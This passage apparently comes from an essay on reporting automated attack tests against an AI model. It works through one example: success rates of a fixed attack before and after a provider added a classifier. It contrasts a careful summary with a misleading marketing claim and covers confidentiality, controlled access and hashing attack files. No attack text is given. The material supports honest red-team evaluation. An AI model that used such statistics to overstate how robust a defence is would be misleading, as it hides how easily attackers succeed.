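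| Choice of goals and attacks | Random sample of 125 goals from a list of 400, in random order. One automated attack with constant settings |
| Unit of analysis | Goal |
| Attempts per goal | Five, even after a success |
| Raw counts | Version 1: 18 of 60 goals, 45 of 300 attempts. Version 2: 6 of 60 goals, 9 of 300 attempts |
| Interval method | 95% Wilson interval over goals. Version 1: 19.9% to 42.5%. Version 2: 4.7% to 20.1% |
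| Judge and its error rates | A language model, then two people who did not know the version. The model missed 4 of 56 successes and accepted 9 of 569 failures. The counts use the people's labels |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 125 goals, with no look at the results before then |
| Exclusions | Five goals from 13 June, because the version was uncertain (one goal reached, 2 successes in 25 attempts) |
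| Period of the claim | 1 to 12 June for version 1 and 14 to 25 June for version 2 |

Because the goals were in random order, the patch split them into two comparable groups of 60. Using the goal as the unit also avoids having to estimate how similar the five attempts on a goal are. The share of goals reached fell by 20 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34 points. The table supports this two-sentence summary:

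> The attack reached 18 of 60 randomly chosen goals within five attempts (30%, 95% interval 20% to 43%) before the provider added a classifier on 13 June 2026, and 6 of another 60 afterwards (10%, 5% to 20%). These results apply to one fixed attack on the service as it stood from 1 to 12 June and from 14 to 25 June.

A marketing department could use the same data to write:

> In 625 attempts, our assistant blocked 91% of attacks, with a margin of error of two points. Our latest update cut successful attacks by 80%.

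The 91% block rate is calculated correctly from 56 successes in 625 attempts, but it averages two versions. Version 1, before the update, blocked 85% of attempts and allowed 45 successes, while version 2 blocked 97% and allowed 9. The average also doesn't show that an attacker with five attempts reached 30% of the goals on version 1. The margin of error assumes that the 625 attempts are independent, although they cover only 125 goals.

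The 80% is a relative reduction in successful attempts, while the share of goals reached fell by two-thirds. CONSORT includes both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes, partly because a large relative change can correspond to a small absolute one. The claim also suggests that the update stops attacks in general, but the tester used only one attack, which the provider could see, so the update may have blocked little else.

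### Security and trade secrets

Companies may object that such a report would help attackers. Most of the table is harmless, because an attacker gains little from learning the number of attempts or the interval method. The attacks themselves are more sensitive, but the tester can state how many there were and how they were chosen without publishing them. Success rates by type of goal are harder to report safely, because they show where the defence is weakest. The tester could give these to the provider first and publish them after a fix.

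A log of defence changes could also expose trade secrets, such as how a classifier works or when a company retrains it. Dated version labels avoid most of this risk. A label such as "Version 2, from 14 June" is enough to stop readers from pooling results from before and after the update, even if the provider doesn't say what changed. The labels work only if the provider issues a new one whenever it changes the model, its settings or any part of the defence. An outside tester without access to the provider's records should write "no announced changes", not "no changes".

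The tester can offer controlled access to the raw records. Medical researchers also handle confidential data, and under CONSORT they state where and how others can access anonymised patient records, which don't have to be open to everyone. An attack tester could likewise let an approved evaluator inspect the prompts, responses and exact version history under a confidentiality agreement.

Governments already do some confidential testing. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In March 2026, the centre began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data. These arrangements show that companies will give outsiders sensitive access in some cases, but they don't show that companies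 would hand over a full history of their defences.

Under controlled access, most readers must trust the evaluator who saw the records. A tester can reduce the trust required by publishing a hash of the attack file before the test starts. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different code. The evaluator can later confirm that the tester did not add, remove or rewrite attacks after seeing the results, and the public learns nothing about how the attacks work.
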